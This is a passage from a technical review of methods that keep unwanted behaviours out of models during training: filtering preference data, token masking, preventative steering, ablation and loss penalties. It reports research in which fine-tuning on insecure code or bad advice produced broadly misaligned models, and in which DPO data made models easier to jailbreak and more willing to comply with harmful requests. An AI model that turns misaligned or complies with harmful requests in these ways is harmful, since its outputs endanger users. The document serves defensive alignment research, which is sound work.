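Ranking the whole dataset with the vector took 12 hours on an H100 GPU and cost about $30. LESS took 128 hours and cost $320, and the judge cost $500 in fees. These figures leave out the cost of building the vector. Read literally, the recipe requires GPT-5-mini to score 8,000 × 400 = 3.2 million responses, over four times as many as the judge scored to rank the dataset. The vector is still cheaper than LESS, which used the same 150 examples. It is cheaper than the judge only if such examples can be found at lower cost or the vector is used many times.

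### Dropping whole sources

The dataset records which language model wrote each response. Xiao and Aranguri calculated what share of each model's chosen responses appeared among the 3,000 highest-ranked pairs, then dropped every pair containing a response from any of the four models with the largest shares. In the best run, this cut harmful responses to 1.17% with no loss on GSM8K. The reduction is 84% according to Goodfire and 85% according to the paper.

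That run used a variant of the ranking that scores each pair by its best match among the 150 separate vectors instead of by its similarity to their average. The averaged vector selected a slightly different four and reached 2.33%. But the variant was worse than the average for dropping individual pairs at 12,000 and 30,000, so there was no obvious reason to prefer it in advance.

The method also removes a lot of data. The best run dropped four sources: two InternLM models, Gemma 2 27B and GPT-4o. They had written 92,622 of the chosen responses, so the run removed at least a quarter of the dataset, three times as much as the largest filter. Even the worst of these sources was not especially bad, with 1.44% of its chosen responses in the top 3,000, compared with an average of 0.79% for the dataset. Without a run that drops four sources at random, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement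 comes from the choice of sources.

### Why comparing activations can work, and where it fails

A behaviour vector is built from activations, but training acts through gradients. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) shows how the two are related, starting from the influence function, which estimates how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Researchers usually apply this function to the loss on a single test response, and it then tends to pick out training examples that share words with that response. *Concept Influence* instead applies it to a concept score, f = ⟨a, v⟩, where a is the activation on a test prompt and v is a concept direction.

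A gradient step on one training example changes the weights by −η∇L, which to first order changes the concept score by −η⟨∇f, ∇L⟩. The full calculation, called Concept Influence, also accounts for curvature by placing the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, between the two gradients.

Three approximations turn this into a quick comparison of activations. The first leaves out the Hessian. Since both gradients pass through the activations, the chain rule then gives an influence proportional to

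−⟨v, Mg⟩

Here g is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activation. The matrix M describes how far a weight update that moves the activation on the training example also moves it on the test prompt. The second approximation replaces M with the identity matrix, which amounts to assuming that the movement carries over unchanged. The third treats −g as pointing from the activation for the model's own answer to the activation for the training answer:

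influence ≈ ⟨v, a(training answer) − a(own answer)⟩

Chen and colleagues used this projection difference with persona vectors. Xiao and Aranguri's score has the same form, except for the division by length and the use of the rejected response in place of the model's own answer. A version that takes even less compute keeps only ⟨v, a(training answer)⟩. It doesn't require generating any text, but it also flags examples that would teach the model little because they match what it would have written anyway.

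The assumption about M looks riskiest when the training examples are very different from the test prompts, and the retraining results are consistent with this. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mathematical mistakes, depending on the dataset. They then dropped the highest-ranked examples, retrained, and had a language model rate how evil the retrained models' answers to other questions were. Concept Influence worked better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets, and the projections did so for opinions and medical advice. For mathematical mistakes, the projection that needs the least compute sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples, perhaps because a wrong calculation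 does not look evil even if training on it makes the model's answers more evil.

It was also about as slow as they are. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds, plus the time to compute the inverse Hessian. The projection difference took 142 seconds, and the plain projection took 57 seconds.

The rankings also showed differences within the harmful half. Training on only the top-ranked 10–20% of examples could produce a more evil model than training on the whole mixture. The evil score was about 1 out of 100 after training on the full insecure-code dataset, and roughly ten times higher after training on the selected subset. A model trained on a full dataset can therefore seem almost harmless when tested, even if some of the examples would do real damage if used alone.

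Kowal and colleagues also tried the methods on OpenAssistant, a collection of volunteer-written conversations, of which 2–3% are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its score on a benchmark of multi-turn conversation from 38 to 67 and its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the plain projection ranked safest gave the same 67 and an evil score of 0.8. The plain projection, which needs the least compute of the methods, did best here, although there was little harm to prevent. The result also suggests that most of these conversations were redundant for the benchmark, so heavy filtering loses less performance here than it usually would.

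### Predicting what a preference dataset will teach

Xiao and Aranguri started from a behaviour they could already see in the trained model. Bhalla and colleagues instead tried to predict what a model would learn before training it, based on sparse features of the chosen and rejected responses. They worked with Llama-3.1-8B and Dolci, the post-training data released with Olmo 3.

The feature-led version of their method first groups features that tend to be active together, such as several that respond to refusals. It then groups the preference pairs by which of these features appear in either response. It ignores whether a feature appears in the chosen or the rejected response, because sorting pairs that way would itself make the groups one-sided.

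The method first uses the preference labels at this step. For each pair, a feature counts as +1 if it is active only in the chosen response, −1 if it is active only in the rejected response, and 0 otherwise. The pair's signed score is the average of these values over a feature group. The prediction for a group of pairs is the average signed score within the group minus the average outside it.

Suppose that among pairs about dangerous requests, refusal features are active only in the chosen response 10% of the time and only in the rejected response 40% of the time, so the average, chosen minus rejected, is −0.30. If the average in the rest of the dataset is +0.05, subtracting it gives −0.35, and Bhalla and colleagues would predict that DPO will teach the model to refuse dangerous requests less. The subtraction removes effects common to the whole dataset, such as longer chosen responses that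 activate more features of every kind. They also discard a result if its sign differs between two halves of the data.

The prompt-led version first groups prompts, then looks for response features that the labels favour within each group. It can distinguish a dataset that rewards refusing dangerous requests from one that rewards refusing ordinary requests for advice.

To check both versions, Bhalla and colleagues ran DPO, sampled responses to Dolci prompts from the model before and after, and measured how much each feature group had changed. The feature-led predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the observed changes (R² = 0.9), and the prompt-led predictions accounted for 58% (R² = 0.58). The researchers attribute the difference to the fact that a prompt group often covers only about 0.1% of the data and may not change the model noticeably.

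An R² of 0.9 is high, but the prediction and the check used the same autoencoder and prompts from the same dataset. The result shows that differences between chosen and rejected responses carry over into the model's own responses to such prompts. Independent benchmarks gave some further support. The method had flagged pairs that reward compliance with unsafe requests, and the benchmarks showed that DPO made the model easier to jailbreak.

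Removing flagged data may not work even when the prediction is correct. Bhalla and colleagues used text patterns to find and remove examples from one prompt group, requests for fan fiction on taboo subjects, but DPO still strengthened the behaviour somewhat. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in the SFT data. They argue that the model had already learned the behaviour there, and that other, related preference pairs amplified it.

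### Relabelling without the model's own activations

An internal signal also needs to be compared with external signals that take less compute. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) builds sparse features without using the activations of the model being trained. A separate model computes a text embedding for each response, which is a list of numbers representing the text's meaning. The method subtracts one response's embedding from the other's, then uses an autoencoder to describe the difference with only 32 features, about four of which are active at a time.

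In votes from LMArena, a site where users compare responses, refusing lowered a response's predicted chance of winning by 31 percentage points after adjustment for length. In HH-RLHF, an older preference dataset, complying with violent or illegal requests instead lowered the predicted chance of winning by 14 points. Mixing the two datasets would give a model contradictory training on whether to refuse.

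Movva and colleagues swapped the labels of the 1,000 LMArena pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature, then fine-tuned a reward model on the data. Its accuracy on the safety part of the RewardBench 2 benchmark rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and its accuracy elsewhere did not fall measurably. They tested only the reward model, and a policy trained with it might improve less. Still, they needed far fewer swaps than Xiao and Aranguri, and their features came from outside the model. Together with the judge's better result from dropping 3,000 pairs, this suggests that an internal signal is not always necessary when a behaviour is plainly visible in the text.

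### Masking tokens in pretraining

Deleting a whole document wastes data if only a few sentences are unwanted. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead filtered pretraining data token by token. They trained language models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to keep out medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology. Medical knowledge was a stand-in for dangerous knowledge that models this small cannot acquire.

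A model at the start of pretraining has not yet learned useful concepts, so the signal had to come from other networks. Rathi and Radford took an existing sparse autoencoder for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and found 600 features with medical descriptions. They counted a token as medical if its activation was at least four standard deviations above the mean on two or more of these features. They extended the label to neighbouring tokens with any positive activation on a medical feature, so that it could cover whole phrases such as "insert the catheter". Running Gemma over the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so they used its labels to train a linear probe on a much smaller model that reads text in both directions, and they filtered the corpus with this probe.

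The experiments compared two ways of filtering medical tokens. Loss masking excludes the tokens from the loss but keeps them as context. Token removal also excludes them from the loss, and replaces them with a placeholder so that the model never sees them.

At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. When whole documents were removed instead, the fraction was about 1/30. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with scale. Filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams and kept their scores in subjects outside biology and medicine, though token filtering slightly reduced performance in biology. They were also harder to retrain on medicine than a model whose medical knowledge had been suppressed after pretraining. An attacker needed 13 times as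 much medical text to restore the knowledge after token removal as after suppression.

The models trained with token removal learned to refuse medical questions at twice the baseline's rate, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones, despite the worry that a model needs to know a subject in order to refuse questions about it. Models trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer medical questions than the baseline, and those trained with document filtering refused many ordinary questions. Rathi and Radford think the model learns to separate familiar from unfamiliar material. This would not help it tell two unfamiliar subjects apart, and the filtered models were indeed worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease.

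The method depends heavily on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of them, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A lower threshold, which removes more tokens, could compensate for a poor classifier if the model was large enough, but it somewhat reduced general performance. It is uncertain how far the trend continues, because a much larger model might learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses.

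### Which edit to use

Dropping an example is the safest choice when it mainly teaches the unwanted behaviour. If the detector is wrong, the model loses one useful example, and in the OLMo 2 experiments even dropping 30,000 pairs did not measurably harm mathematics or instruction following.

Swapping the preferred and rejected responses has a larger effect than dropping the pair, whether it helps or harms. In the two-response example, swapping 12 of flattery's 62 wins produces a tie, whereas dropping requires 24. Swapping 24 would leave flattery winning only 38 comparisons, so DPO would train the model to avoid it. That makes sense when the developer wants the opposite behaviour, as with refusing dangerous requests. But a swap also reverses any other differences between the two responses, such as better reasoning, and swapping a wrongly flagged pair trains the model against a good preference.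 A developer should therefore read a sample of the flagged pairs before swapping, to check that the rejected response really is the better one.

Token masking works well for material confined to identifiable passages, such as medical facts, but less well for a style that runs through a whole response. When Bhalla and colleagues added broad traits such as formality and overconfidence to 5% of the training data, token filtering suppressed them less reliably than reward shaping, steering or inoculation prompting did. Token filtering works better on formatting habits, which appear at particular tokens. If later tokens can reveal the masked material, removing it is safer than masking its loss, although removal makes the context less coherent.

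Dropping a source requires a record of where each response came from, and it makes sense only if the source is mostly replaceable. It can remove bad examples that fall below any threshold for individual pairs, but it also removes good ones. It would be worth trying to regenerate or regrade the source's responses first, since the original grading may be at fault.

All of these edits require examples to act on, but Bhalla and colleagues could find few preference pairs responsible for one case of general sycophancy. In reinforcement learning, any filter has to work during training.

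## Fine-tuning experiments: adding or removing a direction in the forward pass

Filtering works only if developers can find the examples that cause a behaviour. Preventative steering and concept ablation leave the dataset unchanged and alter the model's activations during fine-tuning, so developers need a direction for the unwanted concept but not a list of the examples that teach it.

### The two procedures

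Adding or removing a direction first requires computing one. In *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) computed a direction for evil behaviour using the persona-vector method, with one system prompt meant to elicit evil and another meant to elicit helpfulness. They used a judge model to discard questions where either prompt failed. Computing the direction took less than one GPU-hour.

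Casademunt and colleagues (2025) introduced concept ablation fine-tuning. According to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026), that method instead took directions from sparse autoencoders and from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most.

The developer then chooses a layer and, for steering, a strength. There is no formula for either. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, took most of their layers from earlier studies, such as layer 20 of 28 for sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B. They had no earlier study to follow for a 14-billion-parameter model with 48 layers, so they chose layer 34, which is at the same relative depth. Kaczér and colleagues tried strengths from 1 to 5 and settled on 5, because lower values protected less and could make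 the model's answers more incoherent. Strengths do not carry over between studies, because each one multiplies a vector whose length depends on the model and the layer.

During training, software changes the activation z at the chosen layer in every forward pass. Steering replaces z with z + αv, and ablation replaces it with z − ⟨z, v⟩v. The loss, backpropagation and the optimizer work as usual. At deployment, the developer turns the change off and runs the model with only its trained weights.

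### A model with one weight

Suppose a model expresses a trait with strength w + α, where w is its only trainable weight and starts at 0, and α is the strength of the steering. The training data show the trait at strength 1, and the loss is ½(w + α − 1)². The gradient with respect to w is w + α − 1, so training stops at w = 1 − α. Without steering, w reaches 1. With α = 0.8, w reaches only 0.2, so the model expresses the trait at strength 0.2 once the developer removes the steering.

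At α = 1.5, the weight ends at −0.5, below where it started. This matches the finding of Grant and colleagues that strong steering can weaken a trait the model already has. At α = −0.8, the weight ends at 1.8, because suppressing the trait during training makes the weight learn more of it.

Under ablation, the trait's strength is 0 for any value of w. The loss stays at ½ and its gradient with respect to w is zero, so w keeps its initial value, whether that is 0 or 0.3. In a full network, backpropagation applies the same projection to the gradient, so the earlier layers receive no gradient along v.

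Steering adds the trait's direction during fine-tuning, which accounts for the part of the data that the trait explains, so little error remains there for training to reduce. Ablation removes the direction and leaves that error in place, and training may still reduce it through other weights. Fel and colleagues found that removing a direction in vision models can leave information about the concept in a nonlinear form.

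### Planted traits in Llama-3.1-8B

Bhalla and colleagues tested steering on traits that they had put into the data themselves. Working with Llama-3.1-8B and the Dolci data, they planted five traits in separate experiments:

- cheerfulness
- conflict avoidance, which means declining to take positions on contested questions
- formality
- overconfidence
- "goblin weave", the habit of working the word "goblin" into scenarios and explanations

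For SFT, they rewrote the existing responses to 5% of the prompts so that they showed the trait. For DPO, they made new pairs for 5% of the prompts, each with a chosen response that showed the trait and a neutral rejected response. They altered both stages because the ordinary model hardly ever shows some of these traits, so DPO alone would have little to strengthen. The altered data were enough to teach every trait. After training in the goblin experiment, half of the model's responses to prompts from OLMES, a suite of capability tests, mentioned goblins.

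The researchers had GPT-4.1-mini write a separate set of prompts, each with one response that showed the trait and one that did not. They computed the direction as the difference in mean activations between the two kinds of response, using an SFT model that had never seen the altered data. They then checked that the vector could detect the trait and elicit it.

They then compared four interventions: steering toward the trait, reward shaping, inoculation prompting and token filtering. They didn't test filtering whole examples, because removing exactly the planted examples would reproduce an ordinary training run. They gave each model prompts from OLMES and from Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and GPT-4.1 judged how many of the responses showed the trait.

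The interventions greatly reduced the traits compared with the altered DPO model, though the size of the reduction varied by trait and method. Token filtering was the least reliable because most of these traits are diffuse. Formality, for example, shows in word choice and sentence structure throughout a response, so the model can still learn it from the tokens that a filter leaves in the loss. Goblin weave is the exception among the five traits because it consists largely of particular words.

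With a planted trait, unlike one learned from natural data, the researchers know the cause and have an unaltered model that shows how far the trait should fall. The result is therefore good evidence that steering can keep a trait out of the weights when the direction is right, but much weaker evidence that a developer could find the right direction in practice. The two responses in each altered pair differed mainly in the trait, and the researchers built the direction from responses with the same kind of contrast. In natural preference pairs, flattery is mixed with qualities such as length and warmth, which a direction can also pick up, and the model may have learned some flattery before DPO began.

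### Refusals, and training that works around the vector

Ordinary DPO on Dolci made models refuse harmful requests less often, and Bhalla and colleagues tried to reverse this by using steering to amplify refusal. Their first version changed the activations only while the model processed the chosen responses, and it did not work very well.

To find out why, they added a refusal vector from the SFT model to each trained model's activations at a range of strengths and recorded how often the model refused. The resulting dose-response curve is normally S-shaped, with few refusals at low strengths, a steep rise, and many refusals at high strengths. In the model trained with steering on chosen responses, the same vector had less effect. Recomputing the vector from the trained model restored only part of the effect, so training had apparently weakened the direction as well as moving it.

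Adding a second weight to the one-weight model shows how this can happen. Suppose the later layers multiply what they receive by a weight u, which starts at 1, so the trait's strength is u(w + α). If w starts at 0.5, α is 1.5 and the target strength is 1, the initial strength of 2 is too high. Training can reach the target by lowering w to −0.5, as the developer wants, or by lowering u to 0.5, which makes the model half as sensitive to the direction. Because the vector is the same at every step, gradient descent can adjust the weights over many steps to offset it.

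Bhalla and colleagues argue that this is likely when the data teach the opposite of what the steering is meant to amplify. In Dolci, the rejected responses to harmful requests are sometimes refusals, and DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses. Their second version therefore added the refusal vector while the model processed the rejected responses. The vector is meant to account for the refusal, so that penalizing the response does less to weaken the model's own tendency to refuse. This version worked better and left the refusal vector more usable. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that reward shaping avoids the difficulty because it does not force the change through one layer. The curves fit this explanation, but the experiment did not isolate the mechanism.

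### Emergent misalignment as a test case

Most independent tests of the two methods use emergent misalignment. In the original experiment, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 6,000 coding answers with hidden security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Later studies got the same effect with bad medical, legal or financial advice. Researchers usually sample answers to eight open-ended questions and have a judge model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish.

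This is a useful test for methods that act on activations. Every training example may contain the narrow fault, so a filter would have to throw away the whole dataset. Researchers can also measure the narrow lesson and the broad misbehaviour separately to see whether an intervention blocks one without the other.

The test is also fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect depends heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data. In the original experiment, broad misalignment largely disappeared when the same insecure code came with an educational purpose. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, did not find that difference in the judged answers of Qwen2.5-14B. There, 1.8% to 5.2% of the insecure-code models' answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for the educational models. Rates also vary with the questions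 and the judge, so the informative comparisons are those within a single study, especially those against a random direction.

### Steering: large reductions, uneven costs

Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four harmful datasets, with and without the evil vector. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers, first to general questions and then to questions from the same field as the training data.

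| Training data | General, ordinary training | General, steered | Same field, ordinary training | Same field, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.01 | 0.08 | 51.60 | 51.28 |
| Legal advice | 25.29 | 1.00 | 22.73 | 3.93 |
| Medical advice | 19.75 | 0.17 | 51.73 | 29.67 |
| Security advice | 26.25 | 1.75 | 16.83 | 6.17 |

Steering cut general misalignment by 97% on average, compared with about 42% for inoculation prompting. But except on code, it also kept the model from learning much of the narrow behavior it was being trained on. With the 32-billion-parameter version, harmful medical answers fell from 64% to 3%. That loss does no harm here, but if a legitimate skill, such as writing convincing villains, is close to an unwanted trait, steering might block that skill too.

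One of the alternatives in the study avoided this drawback and used no activations. Kaczér and colleagues mixed 5% ordinary, harmless conversations into the training data, choosing those that deliberately misaligned models predicted much worse than the aligned model did. This cut general misalignment by 94%, and the models still learned the narrow task, though they gave more incoherent answers than the steered models. Each of these figures comes from a single training run.

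Steering did not hurt learning on harmless tasks with fixed training text. The models learned to do algebra with redefined operators about as well with steering as without it, and they scored 49% on questions in Faroese, compared with 42% without steering.

In reinforcement learning, however, adding the evil vector prevented the model from improving at school mathematics. Ordinary training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B from 66% to 91%. With the vector at strength 1, accuracy stayed at 66%, and at strength 5 it fell to 38%, averaged over three runs. When the prompt asked for evil instead, final accuracy was still 91%. The vector probably hurt accuracy because the steered model writes its own training responses in reinforcement learning. If the vector makes those responses worse, few of them earn a high reward, and the updates have little good behaviour to reinforce.

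Tang and colleagues looked for less obvious side effects. Chen and Arditi's *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (2025) had favoured the method because it preserved accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but had not measured refusals. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on data showing either sycophancy or hallucination (making up facts) while steering toward the same trait at strengths up to 3. Steering changed MMLU accuracy by at most 2.1 percentage points, and the models' outputs stayed coherent.

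The traits themselves persisted under steering. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models' trait scores were between 89% and 100%. At the highest steering strength, the sycophancy scores were still 28%, 60% and 76%, and the hallucination scores were 70%, 77% and 95%. These reductions are much smaller than the 97% reduction above, but the training data here contain direct examples of the trait. In the one-weight model, if the data show the trait at strength 5 instead of 1, steering with α = 0.8 leaves 4.2 for the weight to learn.

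The hallucination vector did much more to preserve refusals than to prevent hallucination. After fine-tuning on the hallucination data, Qwen2.5-7B complied with 72% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, and steering at strength 3 reduced this to 4%. In the other two models, compliance fell from 61% to 22% and from 91% to 6%.

That unintended effect was beneficial, but sycophancy steering had mixed effects. In Llama-3.1-8B, compliance on HarmBench rose from 8% to 12%. In Qwen2.5-14B, it did not change, but compliance with the unsafe prompts in XSTest rose from 42% to 59%. These results also come from single runs, so the smaller shifts may be noise. A developer who checked only MMLU and the target trait would have missed all of these shifts.

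### Ablation: the direction and the operation both matter

Casademunt and colleagues reported that ablation reduced emergent misalignment from training on insecure code about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B. Drake and Eberstadt tried ablating a single direction in the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B, using the difference between the mean activations for misaligned and aligned answers. They trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which updates a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Ablating this direction lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 4.75% to 1.6%, while ablating a random direction lowered it only to 4.4%. An inoculation prompt that presented the code as a requested security exercise lowered it to 0.0%.

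Removing the direction left the model's tendency to write insecure code largely intact compared with removing a random one: 8.0% of its code was insecure, against 10.4% for the random control. However, the figure was about 28% after ordinary fine-tuning, so removing any direction may have made the model learn this behavior less well. Drake and Eberstadt ran each condition once.

Nadaf got a more complete result by removing several directions at once. To find them, Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B on identical responses under two system prompts, one describing a reckless speaker and the other a careful one. Because the text was the same, the difference in activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. Removing the subspace spanned by these directions during LoRA training on harmful advice lowered broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, over three training runs. Removing a random subspace with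 the same number of dimensions left it at 27.5%.

But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour. Its score for giving bad advice in the training field fell from 0.90 to 0. Nadaf suggests that reckless advice may be part of the same trait, in which case any ablation of the trait would also remove the advice. These measurements can't show whether that is true, because the narrow and broad scores came from the same alignment ratings.

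Nadaf also removed the subspace from the weight gradient while leaving the forward pass unchanged. Broad misalignment was 26.6%, against 26.7% without the edit. The edit stopped the chosen weight matrices from changing along the subspace, but the activations still contained it. Grant and colleagues got a similar result when they set the gradient's component along the evil direction to zero. Timing also mattered, as misalignment fell by about a third when Nadaf removed the subspace only after training.

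A direction from one dataset may not work for another. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), training Olmo-3.1-32B on bad medical advice made 4.48% of its answers misaligned. Removing a direction from that model lowered the rate, but removing one from a version trained on insecure code raised it. Drake and Eberstadt likewise found that removing the insecure-code direction did not help a medical-advice model, whereas removing the model's own direction halved the rate. This is a practical problem, because a model's own direction is available only after someone has trained a misaligned version. Nadaf's subspace and the persona vectors avoid it because both come from the model before fine-tuning.

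Finally, subtracting a direction is different from removing it by projection. Drake and Eberstadt subtracted the misalignment direction while training all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from 24% to 50% on average over three runs, while random vectors of the same length left the rate between 15% and 19%. Subtraction corresponds to a negative α in the one-weight model. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that taking the direction away can increase misalignment when the training data are openly harmful. But projection worked for Nadaf on data that were also openly harmful, which suggests that subtraction caused the increase. The comparison is not clean, because Nadaf used a larger model and trained it with LoRA.

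## Controlled tests of loss terms where the unwanted cue is known

Developers normally switch off steering and ablation before they deploy a model. In the earlier linear case, steering left the model's reliance on a concept unchanged, and ablation left it at its starting value. A penalty in the loss acts on the weights that create the reliance, so its effect should last. To check this, researchers need a task where they know which cue the model should use, which it should ignore, and the right answer when the two disagree. They rarely know all three for preference data, so the cleanest tests use images.

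### Birds and backgrounds

Waterbirds is a standard test in which a model classifies birds as landbirds or waterbirds. Each image combines a photograph of a bird with a photograph of a place. Fel and colleagues built a version with 2,066 training images in which every waterbird appears over water and every landbird over land. A model can therefore predict the training labels equally well from the bird or the background. The test set has 512 images, showing each of 256 new birds on both backgrounds.

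The measure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird and background. A model that used only the background would score 0% on waterbirds over land but would still classify half of the test images correctly.

The researchers used DINOv2, a pretrained image model, as the encoder. It turns each picture into 384 numbers, which a small readout network turns into a class score. To find the background direction, they showed the encoder 64 birds, each on both backgrounds, and averaged the difference in activations. This required no labels for the birds. They then trained on the confounded images, with a penalty on the readout's reliance on that direction.

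When the whole network could train, ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 51.6%, averaged over three runs, so the model was using both cues. A penalty at the last layer raised this accuracy to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on which reliance measure the penalty used. A penalty at an intermediate layer gave 85.9% to 93.8%, which was better than removing the background direction at the same layer.

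With a frozen encoder, every penalty gave more than 94% accuracy, but the simpler method of removing the direction worked about as well. The penalty therefore has little advantage for a developer who keeps the encoder frozen and cares only about accuracy.

A trainable encoder can shift its representation of the background to another direction, so Fel and colleagues recomputed the direction during training, usually every 100 steps. In one set of runs with updates every 50 steps, accuracy rose from about 85% to about 95% after the first update and stayed there. With updates every 5,000 steps, the model's reliance on the background grew again between updates. The right interval depends on how fast the encoder changes, and so partly on the learning rate.

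The result depends on the 64 birds shown on both backgrounds. In the training images, waterbirds appear on water and landbirds on land, so a direction computed from the average difference between backgrounds would also capture the difference between the birds. Showing the same bird on both backgrounds separates the two. A developer who had such pairs could also label the birds and add them to the training set. The experiment therefore shows that a penalty can correct a shortcut using a few counterexamples without class labels, but not that it can do so without any counterexamples.

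### Why a good detector can be a poor direction

With the encoder frozen, the results depended on the choice of direction and hardly at all on the choice of reliance measure. Fel and colleagues estimated the background direction in two ways from the same balanced images, then applied the same penalty at the same strength. Worst-group accuracy was about 90% with the difference of means and about 80% with the direction of a logistic probe.

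The direction that best detects a concept can differ from the direction along which activations change. A small example shows how this can make a penalty ineffective.

Suppose an activation has two numbers. Changing the background from land to water adds (1, 0) to it, and changing the bird from a landbird to a waterbird adds (0.6, 0.8). In a balanced sample the bird's effect averages out, so the difference of means between water and land backgrounds is (1, 0). But the first number is an imperfect detector of water, because it also rises when a waterbird replaces a landbird. The direction (0.8, −0.6) is a better detector, because changing the bird changes the score along it by 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0, so only the background affects the score.

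Suppose that a strong penalty makes the readout completely insensitive to the chosen direction. If that direction is the difference of means, the readout's weights must have the form (0, k). Changing the background then has no effect on the class score, and changing the bird moves it by 0.8k. If it is the probe's direction, the weights must have the form (0.6k, 0.8k). Changing the background then moves the score by 0.6k, compared with k for changing the bird, so the model still relies on the background even though the penalty is zero.

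In general, if the concept varies along direction v and the activations have covariance matrix Σ, a least-squares probe points along Σ⁻¹v. The two directions are guaranteed to match only when the activations vary equally in every direction. The same distinction applies to sparse autoencoders, which use one set of weights to detect a feature and another to write it back into the activation. Fel and colleagues recommend using the first set for detection and the second for penalties.

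They also tested a range of directions on either side of the difference of means. Each one maximizes R²Vᵞ, where R² is the squared correlation between the concept and the projection onto the direction, V is the variance of the activations along the direction, and γ sets how much the variance counts. γ = 0 gives the least-squares probe and γ = 1 gives the difference of means. At larger values, the result approaches the direction of greatest variance, regardless of what causes that variance. Worst-group accuracy was 61% to 63% at γ = 0, rose quickly as γ increased, levelled off between γ = 1 and γ = 2, and fell at higher values. The difference of means is therefore one of many directions that work about equally well, and it is the easiest to compute.

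Part of the probe's disadvantage may come from a weaker penalty. These runs used gradient-times-input, which grows with the size of the activation's projection onto the direction. In the two-number example, the average squared projection is about twice as large along the difference of means as along the probe's direction, so the same λ penalizes reliance on the probe's direction less. Tuning λ separately for each direction might narrow the gap, but it would not close it in the example, where the background keeps its influence however strong the penalty is.

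### Penalties that apply only in some cases

A cue can be acceptable in one context and not in another, so Fel and colleagues apply the penalty only when a chosen context feature is active. For example, a rule could penalize reliance on a dog's ears only in pictures where a feature for the tongue is active. The contexts and cues are both features of a sparse autoencoder, so nobody has to mark the tongues and ears by hand.

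The researchers tested this on a frozen DINOv3 image model, using an autoencoder with 300 features. For pictures of golf balls, one rule was that the trained readout should rely on the tee if there was one and otherwise on the ball. To check whether it followed the rule, they hid parts of the pictures and measured how far the golf-ball score fell. In pictures with a tee, hiding the tee lowered the score by about 27% and hiding the ball by about 7%. For a second readout, trained to rely on the ball in every picture, hiding the ball lowered the score by about 50% and hiding the tee had no effect. In pictures without a tee, the two readouts behaved alike.

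The method worked just as well when the rule was to rely on a watermark if one is present, which no developer would want. Hiding the watermark lowered the class score by about 33%. The tests measured changes in this score, not accuracy on new pictures. They show that researchers can control what a small readout depends on, but someone still has to choose a sensible rule.

### Chest X-rays and an AI agent

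In the bird test, Fel and colleagues knew that the background was the problem. They then tested whether an AI agent could find the shortcut in a medical task, detecting pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest drain visible in the image, so a model can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. The researchers selected 1,152 training images from the CheXpert dataset. Half showed both a pneumothorax and a drain, and half showed neither.

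They trained a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features on the outputs of RAD-DINO, an image model for X-rays, and kept the 120 features that best separated images with and without pneumothorax. For each feature, they gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 the five training images that activated it most, with the active areas highlighted, and had it rate how likely the feature was to be a shortcut. In one prompt, they told the model that every pneumothorax case had a drain. In the other, they didn't mention drains and asked only about cues that were not evidence of the disease. The first prompt led to 24 selected features and the second to 38, with 18 features in both sets. The second set also included features for electrode leads, text printed on the image and image borders.

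The selected features then took the place of drain labels. Within each diagnosis, the researchers compared the 40% of images where the features were most active with the 40% where they were least active. The average difference gave one direction. They added more directions to capture how the differences varied, since drains can be on either side of the chest and run at different angles. Eight directions worked better than one.

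Without a penalty, worst-group accuracy was 33.3%. Training the same readout on balanced data, where drains no longer predicted the diagnosis, raised it to 56.0%. Several of the penalties based on the agent's features matched or exceeded 56.0%. The prompt that didn't mention drains worked about as well as the one that did.

However, the procedure used drain labels in two steps, which a hospital that did not suspect drains could not have carried out. The agent never saw the labels, but the 600 images used to compute the directions came from a pool that the researchers had balanced by drain status. They also chose the penalty strength and the number of directions by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which requires knowing which patients have a drain.

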